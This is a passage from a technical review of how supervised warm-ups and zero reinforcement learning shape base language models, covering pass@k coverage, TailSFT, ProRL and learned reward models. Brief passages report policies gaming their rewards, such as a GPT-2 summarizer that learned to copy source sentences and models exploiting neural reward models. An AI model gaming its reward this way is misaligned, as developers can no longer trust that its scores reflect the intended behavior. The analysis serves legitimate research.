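In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found that supervised examples could help a base model improve more during reinforcement learning. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Under the same reinforcement learning, Qwen improved far more than Llama. Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either. When the team fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviors first, Llama caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning.

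Some examples showed the same behaviors but ended in wrong answers, and Llama did about as well after training on them as after training on correct solutions. This comparison is the most informative because it separates two things that ordinary SFT teaches together, correct solutions and ways of searching for them. The result suggests that Llama did not need to see correct solutions to get most of the benefit.

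Wrong solutions still show what a long answer looks like, so this control can't rule out that Llama only learned to write more. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, and those examples did not help. The useful examples made Llama more likely to try several approaches. Some of those attempts reached the target, which gave reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce. Countdown suits this strategy unusually well because a player can solve it by trial and error and check each attempt with simple arithmetic.

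The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both, SFT changed how often the model produced behavior that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Zeng and colleagues used examples that contained little checking, and their model checked less after reinforcement learning, whereas Gandhi and colleagues used examples full of checking, which helped their model.

But a base model does not always need to be shown these behaviors. In runs by Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B learned to check and backtrack through zero RL alone, and Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B came to check results and work through cases three to four times as often as before. Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than these models, may have produced useful checks too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen them in the time available.

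Xiaomi ran the comparison on a stronger base model, MiMo-7B, and described the results in a 2025 technical report. The base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, and zero RL raised that to 56.4%. SFT alone reached 58.7%, and reinforcement learning after SFT reached 68.2%. Reinforcement learning added more to the base model's score (23.5 points) than to the SFT model's (9.5 points), but the run that started from the SFT model finished 11.8 points higher.

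The base model already succeeded in about a third of its attempts, so the examples must have done more than help it find a first correct answer. They may have supplied better methods or longer solutions that the base model rarely wrote. Xiaomi took some of its examples from other models, so the warm-up also exposed MiMo to reasoning that might have taken much longer to emerge from reinforcement learning on its own outputs. R1's short cold-start stage, by contrast, raised the starting score on AIME but not the final one.

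Xiaomi also included synthetic reasoning data in the pre-training of MiMo's base model, which probably helped the zero-RL run as well. The zero-RL run therefore started with some supervised reasoning, though less than the run it is paired with.

### Tasks with an unfamiliar format

A supervised warm-up can be very useful even if it teaches the model only the required format. Mathematics answers are common in pre-training text, but a task that involves calling software tools may require a sequence of tags and commands that the base model has almost never seen. Suppose a model follows the required format once in 1,000 attempts and gets half of those right. Only about 0.4% of groups of eight attempts would then contain a successful answer. If SFT made the format nearly certain and changed nothing else, about 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

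In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) trained models on a task of this type. Their system, ReVISE, answers questions about images and can call tools that detect objects, zoom in, find edges or estimate depth. The model has to put its reasoning, tool calls and answer in separate tags. It also has to write a particular keyword when it reconsiders something, because the reward goes up by one point if the keyword appears with a correct answer and down by one if it appears with a wrong answer.

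The team built a warm-up set of about 4,000 examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and removed the faulty ones by hand. In some examples, the model confirmed a tool's result. In others, it detected a mistake and called the tool again, or ignored the tool and examined the image directly. The team then trained the model using GRPO on about 50,000 questions, with eight answers per question.

On CVBench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.89% after SFT alone. Reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format raised that to 79.24%, and adding rewards for self-correction and for locating objects raised it to 83.83%. Every reinforcement learning run here began from the SFT model, so the scores don't show how the results would differ without the SFT warm-up.

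The starting checkpoint also limits how much the result shows about base models. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the pretrained weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, but the baseline in their results, which has none of their training, is the instruction-tuned version, so they probably started from that. An instruction-tuned model can follow a prompt that describes the tools and tags, as the prompt for ReVISE does. A true base model would probably follow it less often and have more to gain from SFT. Skipping the warm-up on an instruction-tuned model removes only the latest of several rounds of supervised training.

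The same paper suggests that the content of the examples can matter as much as the format. Examples from ReVPT, an earlier tool-using system, did not show self-correction. SFT on them gave 74.89% on CVBench, 3 points less than SFT on the ReVISE examples. But the ReVISE examples lowered the score on MMStar, a broader test of image understanding, from 52.61% to 47.53%, so examples that prepare a model for one task can hurt its performance on another.

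Cheng and colleagues also trained versions without tools, using SFT on ordinary examples followed by ordinary GRPO. On CVBench, reinforcement learning lowered the smaller model's score from 82.78% to 72.90% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 79.12% to 83.32%. Across all nine benchmarks, the larger model's average fell from 69.15% in its instruction-tuned form to 63.84% after this additional SFT, then rose to 71.84% after reinforcement learning. The paper reports one score for each version, so some of these changes may come from chance differences between runs.

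### How TailSFT tries to protect coverage

SFT can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) designed a version of SFT to prevent this in *TailSFT*. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every example answer, even those the model already produces easily, which takes probability away from other answers, some of which may be useful in reinforcement learning.

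TailSFT stops training, at least temporarily, on the examples where the model has improved most:

1. Before training, compute the base model's average loss per token on every example answer, $\ell_0$.
2. At each training step, draw a batch and compute the current loss on each answer, $\ell_t$.
3. Rank the answers by $\ell_t-\ell_0$. The most negative values belong to the answers on which the model has improved most.
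4. Drop a fixed share of the batch, starting with the most negative values.
5. Update the model on the remaining answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

If the loss on one answer has fallen from 2.0 to 0.8 and the loss on another from 0.7 to 0.6, TailSFT drops the first, because the model has already learned a lot from it. A filter that drops the answer with the lowest current loss would remove the second. In some experiments, TailSFT dropped a quarter of each batch throughout training. In others, the share rose gradually from zero to half.

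Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on a small transformer that finds routes through graphs, each with eight valid routes. Pre-training used a randomly chosen valid route for each graph, and SFT used the one route selected by a complicated rule. Only the rule's route earned a reward. A model that chose evenly among the valid routes would have a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of about 66%. SFT can easily improve pass@1. But if the model learns a rule that finds the rewarded route on most graphs and applies it to all of them, it will never find the rewarded route on the others, however many times it tries.

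Standard SFT gave the best cross-entropy and pass@1 in this task, but all three filtering methods gave a much better pass@8. TailSFT was slightly worse than the simpler filters that ignore the starting loss. Every graph had the same room for improvement, so comparing with the starting loss only added noise.

The team also proved that, in a simplified setting, filtering relative to the base model with a well-chosen threshold covers the target distribution at least as well as standard SFT or any fixed loss threshold. The target is the base model's own distribution with all the wrong answers removed. Standard SFT does worse because it copies the frequencies in the training sample and gives no probability to good answers missing from the sample.

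This theorem covers only one question and assumes every training example is correct, so standard SFT would answer that question correctly every time. It shows that filtering can preserve a wider variety of good answers, but it doesn't show that filtering raises pass@k on new questions. That depends on how training on some questions affects answers to others, which only an experiment can determine.

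### What TailSFT does to pass@16

Malladi and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo 3 7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned it separately on one set of mathematics examples and three sets of programming examples, then measured pass@16. TailSFT beat standard SFT in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 16.8 points, on a test of predicting a program's output.

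Ten of those comparisons changed more than the filtering. For two of the programming sets, BigCode and Magicoder, the standard runs used a learning rate of 0.00003 and the TailSFT runs used 0.00002, so each update was also smaller. TailSFT won all ten, including the comparison with the largest gain. The other eight comparisons varied only the filtering, and TailSFT won five of them. These are the pass@16 scores, in percent, for the seven that also have a base-model score:

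| SFT data | Test | Base model | Standard SFT | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ (short programs) | 75.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | HumanEval+ (short programs) | 79.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | CruxEval-I (predicting inputs) | 70.5 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
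| OpenCodeInstruct | CruxEval-O (predicting outputs) | 32.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 34.6 | 33.5 |

Standard SFT widened coverage on five of these tests and narrowed it on two. The narrowing was clearest on CruxEval-I, where standard SFT raised pass@1 from 25.7% to 29.5% but lowered pass@16, so the model solved some problems more reliably but could no longer solve others within 16 attempts. The BigCode and Magicoder examples lowered pass@16 even more there, to 61.7% and 59.8%. On AIME, training on more than 300,000 worked solutions lowered even the base model's pass@1, and TailSFT recovered only about half of the lost pass@16.

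A lower learning rate can also protect coverage. On MBPP+, standard SFT at a learning rate of 0.00001 reached a pass@16 of 79.5% with the BigCode examples, compared with 78.8% for the selected TailSFT model. With the Magicoder examples, the figures were 80.7% and 78.7%. However, standard SFT's pass@1 was lower by 3.9 points with BigCode and 1.5 points with Magicoder. Filtering is therefore one way to limit how far SFT changes the model, and it may not always be better than lowering the learning rate.

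### What follows after reinforcement learning

Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO from the standard and TailSFT checkpoints, with four answers per question and no KL penalty. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| SFT data and test | Standard, before RL | TailSFT, before RL | Standard, after RL | TailSFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
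| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

The TailSFT models finished ahead in all five comparisons. On the programming tests, they started with lower pass@1, so choosing the checkpoint with the best pass@1 would have been wrong each time. In the three comparisons that varied only the filtering, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.6 points. The larger BigCode and Magicoder gains may be partly due to the lower learning rate. No GRPO run started from the standard checkpoints trained with smaller steps, so the experiments do not show whether smaller steps would have worked as well as filtering.

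Each score is an average over three evaluation seeds. These show how much a trained model's score varies between evaluations, but not how much it would vary between GRPO training runs. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the team also tried groups of eight and still found an advantage of about 2 points, so the advantage is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

These results show that how a developer carries out SFT affects later reinforcement learning. They don't show whether skipping SFT would have been better, because none of the GRPO runs started from the base model. Standard SFT raised the base model's pass@1 on MBPP+ from 36.8% to more than 50%, so zero RL would have needed to gain more than 13 percentage points to match SFT alone.

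### Predicting whether a warm-up will help

The score right after SFT is a poor guide to the final result. SFT helped Mistral-Small-24B at first but hurt it later, and the ranking of the programming models in the TailSFT experiments changed during reinforcement learning. Malladi and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that pass@k at large $k$ and loss on held-out examples are better predictors.

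The base model's initial success rate limits how much SFT can help by making correct answers more frequent, but it doesn't reliably predict whether SFT will raise or lower the final score. Mistral-Small-24B and MiMo-7B both solved a good share of problems before training, yet SFT lowered Mistral's final score and raised MiMo's. The models differed far more in their SFT examples than in how much room they had to improve. Mistral was trained on short or general answers, and MiMo was trained on long reasoning.

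Developers have a stronger reason to use SFT when the format is unfamiliar to the model, since the format can keep the success rate near zero even when the model understands the problem. A small set of examples may fix that, and a clear prompt may work for a model that already follows instructions. Once the model can use the format, more examples in the same style can do harm. However, 10,000 general examples were already too many for Mistral, while MiMo gained from a far larger set, so the variety of reasoning in the examples and how far SFT pushes the model towards them probably matter more than the count.

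Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can check whether SFT has narrowed the model's coverage. Malladi and colleagues use problems where the base model's pass@16 is not close to 0 or 1. For each problem, they use pass@1 to estimate pass@16 before and after a standard SFT run, assuming independent attempts. They then divide the sum of the decreases in estimated pass@16 by the sum of the increases. A ratio above 1 means that SFT lost more coverage than it gained on these problems.

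Suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 10% to 5% and raises it on another from 30% to 60%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 20% to 32.5%. But estimated pass@16 falls by about 25.5 points on the first problem, about 77 times its rise of 0.33 points on the second, where it was already near 100%.

In the TailSFT experiments, the ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons. TailSFT improved pass@16 on the selected problems in 10 of those 11 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several cases with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio doesn't mean ordinary SFT is the best choice. A high ratio is a sign that SFT is removing answers that zero RL could have used, but a developer would still have to run RL from the base model to find out whether skipping SFT gives a better final score.

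## What models can solve before and after reinforcement learning

TailSFT is meant to stop supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from reducing how many problems a model can solve given many attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) may cause the same loss without any SFT. If so, zero RL, which trains a base model without SFT, mainly makes the model's existing solutions more frequent, and a developer who skips SFT is largely limited to problems the base model could already solve. Researchers usually test this by sampling many answers per question before and after training, then comparing pass@1 with pass@k at a large k.

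### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. The problems need different methods, and reinforcement learning strengthens the one that works on A. Afterward the model solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.01%. These are the average scores on the two problems:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
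| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model leads until k reaches about 10. Beyond that, both models nearly always solve A, so the comparison depends on B, where the base model is better. Training could make the model worse at B in this way even if B were among the training questions. With 16 answers per group, about 97% of A's groups would contain both right and wrong answers at first, but only 15% of B's would, so A would have much more influence on the model's shared weights.

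Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ answers to a question and counting the correct ones, $c$. The estimate is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct answer:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When $k=n$, a single correct answer gives a score of 100%. One success in 1,024 attempts gives an estimated pass@512 of 50% and a pass@1,024 of 100%, so rare successes affect a pass@k curve most at its right-hand end.

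### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics models were all trained with zero RL, most of them by Zeng and colleagues from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Yue's team sampled up to 128 answers per question on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets.

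The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger zero-RL models, Liu and colleagues' best model and DAPO-Qwen-32B (trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO), led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

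On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After zero RL, it solved 19, all among the original 23. Results on programming and image questions showed the same pattern, but the models tested on them started from instruction-tuned or distilled checkpoints, so those results are evidence about reinforcement learning in general rather than zero RL.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it as training went on. The scores are percentages:

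| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | Test questions, pass@1 | Test questions, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised test pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the training set, so much of the drop in pass@256 may come from training repeatedly on a small set of questions.

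The algorithms differed little, though not all of them narrowed coverage. PPO and Reinforce++ had pass@256 scores of 69.2% and 69.7% on the test questions, about the same as the base model. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k, as expected under the coverage account. But adding a KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the base model, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 substantially.

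The team concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. Part of the evidence was that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones. That comparison covered only two AIME problems, so the pass@k curves are better evidence.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project by researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, challenged this conclusion. Its developers suspected that earlier training runs had covered too few subjects and ended before the models could explore enough. They trained a model for much longer and reported that it learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

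ProRL, however, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. ProRL's results can therefore show what long reinforcement learning does after SFT, but not what zero RL would do in the same time.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, compared ProRL's model with its starting checkpoint question by question, using between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the benchmark. The first version of the model solved 36 questions that the checkpoint never solved, but failed on 163 that the checkpoint had solved. A later version gained 48 and lost 175. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been about equal, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the net loss.

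The starting checkpoint already solved about three quarters of the questions, so training could lose more questions than it could add. The first version failed 6.4% of the questions the checkpoint had solved and solved 4.3% of the rest. These newly solved questions made up only 1.5% of all the questions the first version solved.

Much of ProRL's improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, it was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the starting checkpoint, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the checkpoint scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the checkpoint 40%. ProRL kept a lead on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested, so longer training probably added some solutions, though it did not prevent a larger loss of others.

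### What SFT does from the same starting point

Training a base model on a given set of questions does not always narrow the range of problems it can solve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with zero RL using DAPO. With 256 attempts per question, SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than SFT with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%.

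Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for distillation. A copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored well above the base model at every k they tested. But this benefit depends on the training examples, since ordinary SFT lowered pass@16 on AIME in the TailSFT experiments.

SFT can also weaken skills outside mathematics more than zero RL does, even when it improves mathematics more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, one fine-tuned on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model and the other trained by zero RL on mathematics. On single attempts at AIME 2024, the SFT model scored 63.0% and the zero RL model 33.1%. But SFT lowered the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 66.2% to 22.0%, while zero RL lowered it only to 59.6%. On LiveCodeBench, SFT lowered the score from 29.4% to 18.8%,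 while zero RL raised it to 35.3%.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, including a guess. Guessing matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, which offers four options per question, Qwen3-14B-Base got 36.7% right with one attempt and 100% with 1,024 attempts. After mathematics training, the score with 1,024 attempts fell to 97.5%. This may only mean that the trained model gave the same wrong answer every time on the questions it missed, while the base model's answers varied enough to include the right letter eventually.

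Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether some of the models' solutions were sound. On GSM8K questions that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also checked AIME 2024, after removing problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all of the base model's coverage, but they checked very few problems.

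Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if the model gets both its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering, and its final answer right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is a true test of zero RL, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning.

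The base model caught up with the zero-RL model on ordinary pass@k, as it had in the earlier study. On the stricter measure, the zero-RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems are newer than the base model. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model quickly found sound solutions, and it disappeared on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training questions, all math problems with whole-number answers, prepared the model poorly for Minerva.

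Wen and colleagues prove that a reward that checks only the answer improves reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, and one attempt in ten is sound. The mean reward is then 0.27 and its standard deviation about 0.44. In a large group, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about 1.42 and flawed attempts about −0.16, so training favors sound reasoning.

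Any attempt with the right answer still gets an advantage of about 1.64, however bad its reasoning. In the team's DAPO run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly on almost every attempt, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the solutions. Zero RL can therefore improve reasoning while reinforcing some flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

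The judge's mistakes also accumulate as k grows. If 2% of attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts one in 20 of those, it will accept at least one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The team tried to limit this by judging each solution several times, and one version of the score required every verdict to be favorable. Wrong acceptances would probably help the base model catch up, so they are unlikely to explain the zero-RL model's lead. The judge could explain some of that lead if it wrongly rejected sound but untidy solutions from the base model.

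### Gains and losses on individual questions

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sampled 1,024 answers per question from Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT before and after 200 steps of GRPO. Gemma-3-12B-IT is instruction-tuned, so its run is not zero RL, although they call both models base models. The table shows some of their results. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets.

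| Test | Starting model | RL questions | Pass@1 (%) | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | mathematics | 15.7 → 33.5 | 27 → 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | mathematics | 12.0 → 24.0 | 23 → 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | mathematics | 18.1 → 20.5 | 20 → 18 of 30 |
| CodeContests | Qwen | mathematics | 19.7 → 25.8 | 238 → 240 of 377 |
| CodeContests | Qwen | mathematics and code | 19.7 → 31.6 | 238 → 228 of 377 |
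| BoxNet | Qwen | mathematics | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34 → 51 of 100 |
| BoxNet | Gemma | mathematics | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16 → 30 of 100 |

The changes on AIME are too small to show much. After reinforcement learning, Qwen stopped solving two AIME 2024 problems, one of which it had originally solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. It newly solved two AIME 2025 problems, one 24 times and the other only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for each of Qwen's AIME changes, so chance could easily have produced them.

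Guessing is less likely to affect the CodeContests result, because a program has to pass tests. The model trained on mathematics and code solved 12 questions that the base model never solved and failed on 22 that the base model had solved. The same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the net loss of ten could also be chance. Some of the changes on individual questions are much too large to be chance. The base model solved one question about sums of differences in 375 of 1,024 attempts, by sorting the numbers first. The trained model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. The base model never solved a question about switching on lamps, which the trained model solved 74 times.

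BoxNet is the clearest case of wider coverage. Qwen gained 17 puzzles from training on mathematics alone, and its pass@1 also rose. When the training questions also included code, it solved 67 of the 100 puzzles. Gemma solved more of the puzzles at least once, but its average accuracy fell because it lost more correct answers on puzzles it could already solve than it gained on new ones.

The Berkeley team attributes these mixed results to changes in which strategies a model chooses. Training can make a rare but useful strategy common, or suppress the only one that works on a question, so coverage can rise or fall without the model learning a new one. The team used a language model to classify the methods in 16 answers per question. Qwen used an average of 3.24 methods per question before training and 2.66 afterward. About 13% of its answers after training used a method that did not appear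 in its 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those methods may not have been new, since a method that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

### What no successes in 1,024 attempts means

Language models give almost no answer a probability of exactly zero, and a question that a model never solves in 1,024 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. That limit is the value of $p$ for which

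$$(1-p)^{1024}=0.05.$$

A question with a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce no successes in about 90% of such tests.

How researchers sample answers adds to the uncertainty. In their pass@k tests, Cheng and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability. During training, they sampled from all tokens and at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Training could therefore produce a solution that the test could never sample.

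The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective can multiply a very small probability enormously, which is consistent with some questions becoming solvable only after training. With Gemma, one BoxNet puzzle went from no successes to 749 in 1,024 attempts. Even if the original success rate was as high as 0.29%, training made success about 250 times as likely. Claims that a base model "already contains" every solution are therefore almost impossible to refute by sampling, but they are also little help in predicting what training can achieve in practice.

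The useful limit on zero RL is how readily the model produces answers that training can reward. In the Berkeley runs, the model produced only about 34 answers to each mathematics training question, compared with 1,024 per question in the test. If the trained model solves a new question that the base model failed 1,024 times, it has probably learned from other questions, so pass@k on one question can't set a firm upper limit on what zero RL will solve.

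Poor coverage can still stop training when every question is too hard. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) examined programming tasks on which the starting model never passed all the tests. GRPO failed when only a completely correct program earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test they passed, which gave training something to reinforce, but the rate of complete solutions remained below 1%. It stayed there for about another 450 steps after they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and then the model learned to solve nearly all the tasks. Partial credit served the same purpose as the supervised warm-up that developers often use, but required no example answers.

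## Learned reward models applied to base models

Developers can give a program partial credit for each test it passes, but no rule can score a summary or a letter this way. For such tasks, they use a learned reward model, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers at OpenAI tried a reward model without SFT in 2019, three years before InstructGPT.

### Summaries learned from comparisons

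Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model had to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For these tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a large set of books, which taught it fiction in general but not the style they wanted. The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. For these, reinforcement learning started directly from the pre-trained model, without using the human-written summaries in the datasets. A prompt ending in "TL;DR:" was enough to make GPT-2 attempt a summary.

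Training on the summaries went as follows:

1. Sample four summaries of the same text from GPT-2 and ask a person to choose the best.
2. Train a reward model, which starts as a copy of GPT-2, to predict the choice from the scores $r$ it gives the summaries. If the person chose summary $y_b$ for text $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

3. Train the policy with PPO to earn higher scores, with the original GPT-2 as the reference for the KL penalty.
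4. Collect comparisons of the current policy's summaries and retrain the reward model, 19 times in all.

The reward model therefore learned first from comparisons of the base model's outputs, and later from comparisons of the policy's outputs as training changed them. The team also trained a version in which all 60,000 comparisons used outputs from the original GPT-2. People preferred the version with updated comparisons on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

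The team also ran the same reinforcement learning after SFT on the human-written summaries. On 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, people preferred the policy that had skipped SFT. But that policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the policy that started from SFT.

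Ziegler and colleagues told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and copied sentences were usually true, so training reinforced copying. In a check of 30 summaries from each of two datasets, the copying policy produced 26 and 29 accurate summaries, compared with 11 and 20 for the policy with an SFT warm-up, which had learned to paraphrase but did it badly.

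On ROUGE, which measures overlap with the human-written summaries, the policy with an SFT warm-up scored best and the one without it scored below SFT alone. But on Reddit posts, the labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. They liked the article's first three sentences even more. Skipping SFT let the policy find what the labelers rewarded, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

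### Why base-model text is hard to score

Later projects often use a reward model trained by others, typically on assistants' answers. A base model's early outputs look quite different. Suppose it answers a request in 5% of attempts and otherwise adds more requests, repeats itself or writes both sides of a conversation. About 34% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one answer. In the other 66%, the reward model would have to rank eight outputs unlike its training data. If the base model answered half the time, fewer than 1% of groups would contain no answer.

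GRPO can amplify a reward model's errors. Eight wrong answers all get the same verifiable reward, but a reward model almost never gives eight outputs the same score. Suppose eight outputs are equally useless, and the reward model mistakenly scores four of them 0.1 higher than the others. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.05, so the advantages are 1 and −1. They would be the same if those four outputs were really better and scored 10 points higher. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but consistent errors, such as a preference for longer text, do not.

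The KL penalty can also fail to protect the policy from the reward model's errors when training starts from a base model, because it pulls the policy back towards text that may be unlike the reward model's training data. Ziegler's team avoided this by having people compare the base model's own outputs.

Poor coverage can therefore damage the reward signal as well as exploration. But a learned reward could also make exploration easier, because it can score a rambling answer higher than a list of unrelated questions before the policy has produced any good answer, much like partial credit in programming. Whether this helps depends on how sensibly the reward model ranks poor outputs. All of this is an inference from how reward models and GRPO work. A direct test would compare a reward model's rankings of base-model outputs with people's rankings of the same outputs.

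### Open-ended chat from 7,500 prompts

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a learned reward. In their method, RLMT, the model writes a plan and then a response, and Skywork, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores only the response. They trained with GRPO for 120 steps on about 7,500 real user requests, with eight answers to each. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learned to exploit them, but for requests like these there is no rule that could score the responses instead.

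For comparison, the team trained other copies after a warm-up on 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chat score in this table averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100, and the overall score averages seven benchmarks.

| Version | Llama, chat | Llama, overall | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −28.7 | 1.4 | −20.8 | 10.6 |
| RL without a warm-up | 15.6 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
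| Warm-up only | 11.5 | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.0 |
| Warm-up, then RL | 35.4 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 10.1 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 35.0 |

Without any SFT, both models scored more than 5 points higher on chat than their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Qwen did not need planning for this result, as it scored 23.5 on chat when it responded without a plan. Llama scored 9.8 without a plan, just below Meta's instruction-tuned version.

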